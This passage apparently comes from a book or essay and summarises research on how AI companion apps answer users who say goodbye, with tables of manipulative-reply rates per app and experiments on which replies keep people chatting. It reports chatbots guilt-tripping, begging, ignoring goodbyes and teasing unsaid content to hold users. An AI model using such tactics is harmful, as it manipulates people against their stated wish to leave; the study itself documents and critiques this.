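A need has one advantage: it can be satisfied, unlike the incentive of a business that earns more from longer conversations. The machine in this example would reach its set point after four hours, and further company would take it past that point. Kismet even had a facial expression for when people stayed too long.

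### Apps that discourage goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had a language model play the user in new conversations on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it tried to make the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

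| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

Commercial design, not loneliness, is the better explanation for these apps' replies pressing users to stay. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners gain when people stay longer. The replies came after only four exchanges, and no one has shown that the apps have any internal need that time alone would increase. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such replies or whether they emerged from training, and whether the designers know how common they are. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation,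 shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, though one app can't prove that its business model made the difference.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to their own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a scripted line, and participants could leave or keep talking. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives averages.

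| The chatbot's answer | Messages sent after it | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

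All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one, but not because they enjoyed the conversation more. The hint of something left unsaid worked by making people curious, and its effect was about the same after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. People also wrote back out of anger or politeness. In a sample of those who sent further messages, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

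Begging was among the least effective ways to keep people talking and among the most likely to drive them away. The teasing answer kept people more than twice as long and didn't measurably increase their intention to quit. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has little reason to make its chatbot seem lonely, let alone to give it a real need for company. A machine with such a need could also learn to use the teasing answer.
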